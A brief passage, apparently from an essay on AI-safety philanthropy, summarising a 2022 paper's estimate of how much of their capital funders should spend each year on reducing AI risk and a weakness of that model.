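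Donors face a similar choice about when to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concludes that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. In a summary, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the model does a poor job of handling research by people the funders don't control. This weakness matters more the faster safety research grows without the funders' help.
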